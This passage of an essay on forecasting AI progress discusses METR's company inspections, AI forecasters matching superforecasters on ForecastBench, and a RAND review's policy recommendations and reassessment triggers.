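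Standing panels such as LEAP regularly record what informed people expect and why, which trends can't show. The RAND review recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, so that forecasters get feedback and organisers learn whom to trust. That would improve short-range forecasts by Kahneman and Klein's standard. But nobody yet knows how much weight a good short-range record should give a forecaster's long-range predictions, and outside panels can't react to models that companies haven't disclosed.

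Inspection addresses that problem. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic was the largest single influence on the AI Futures Project's revision, and Davidson wrote after reading it that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised. No survey or panel has changed informed opinion as much in a week. The inspectors also had to rely on judgment, but they had evidence that other forecasters had never seen.

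The inspectors worked within limits that Anthropic largely set. Lorica notes that they didn't have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. In return, METR could disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material, which is much better than silent editing. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

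METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sets out a plan to make such assessments routine by examining each AI company periodically and combining the results into public assessments of the whole industry. METR says it has tried out risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which gave it access to their models. A company that dislikes the findings could presumably withdraw, so a government that depends on inspections has good reason to require them by law.

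### AI forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, compares them with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Dataset questions, which a program generates, ask how numbers such as economic statistics or share prices will change. Market questions come from prediction sites and often concern one-off events.

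The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines the forecasts of several models. On market questions it ranked above the superforecasters' median, which no model had done before. That result is more impressive than matching superforecasters on dataset questions, because language models are well suited to looking up long runs of data.

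Cassi's system and the superforecasters are probably level overall. If they were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap like the one observed about 41% of the time. The data therefore don't show which is more accurate. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would do on newer questions. It planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

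The result is weak evidence on whether AI systems can forecast human-level AI. Market and dataset questions resolve soon enough to rank a new system within about 50 days, so they meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions far better than a question about 2040. AI forecasters also learn from human writing and may have picked up the same belief that fast trends will soon slow down. If so, their agreement with human experts would add very little evidence.

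The main advantage of AI forecasters is that they are cheap and quick. An expert panel can answer a few dozen questions a month, while an AI forecaster can answer thousands a day, including how a forecast would change if a government adopted a given policy. Testing how well they predict AI progress would also be fairly easy, since they could enter the same benchmark tournaments as people.

### How governments use expert timelines

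Official documents rarely commit to a date. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (2025), a RAND report on European policy, concluded that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 set up a research hub on AI and the workforce to plan for a range of possible impacts. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio leads, was meant to appear yearly, but after the first edition in January 2025 it needed updates in October and November because AI was improving too fast for that schedule.

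Officials' advice depends heavily on how long they think they have before AGI arrives. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected. Officials can also confuse forecasts of when a capability will first exist, which computer scientists usually make, with economists' forecasts of when it will change the economy. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

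The RAND review therefore ties each kind of policy to different evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI can demonstrably do, and should assume the earlier of the plausible dates. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts say. Help for workers can mostly wait for visible effects on jobs, provided that governments have built the machinery in advance. The review also makes eight recommendations:

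| Recommendation | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Treat forecasts as scenarios | Plan for plausible and damaging futures, as defence planners do, instead of for one date |
| Set triggers for reassessment | Name observable events that would make old assumptions untenable |
| Ask conditional questions | Forecast how progress would differ under different policies |
| Widen the range of methods | Bring in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology |
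| Test influential models independently | Repeat their calculations and attack their assumptions |
| Fund continuous evaluation | Keep writing new tests, outside the AI companies |
| Monitor more often | Follow several indicators in real time |
| Track how much AI research AI does | Have companies record it in a standard form that they could later share |

Conditional questions would help most with the decision example above. A forecast of a 20% chance of a dangerous capability is of limited use to a minister who doesn't know whether her programme would reduce the chance, reduce the damage or do neither.

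The review's evidence is weaker than its recommendations. It cites Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with amateurs, which Grace had shown to be mistaken in 2016. It also treats the movement towards earlier dates as a strong signal because several "independent" methods agree on it. But these methods share errors for the same reasons that individual researchers do. (Language models wrote most of the review's text under the direction of its human authors, who say that they checked every citation.)

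The proposed triggers quickly became outdated. According to the review, planners should revise any assumption of a long wait once AI can complete several-week software projects on its own or has substantially automated more than half of AI research. AI agents had already built a web browser and a C compiler by March 2026. Anthropic put Claude's share of its research and development at 26% in August. If that share kept rising at the same rate in log-odds as it had since February, it would have passed half in October.

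It is hard to say whether either trigger has been met. Anthropic's figure counts work that Claude "led" under human supervision, which may not be what RAND means by substantial automation, and only Anthropic has the data. The review advises against triggers that set off automatic responses, since AI has passed many remarkable milestones without any dramatic change in policy. That worry is reasonable when thresholds are badly chosen. But if a trigger only calls for a new assessment, someone outside the companies must be able to tell when it has been reached, and the assessment must be finished before AI reaches the next trigger.
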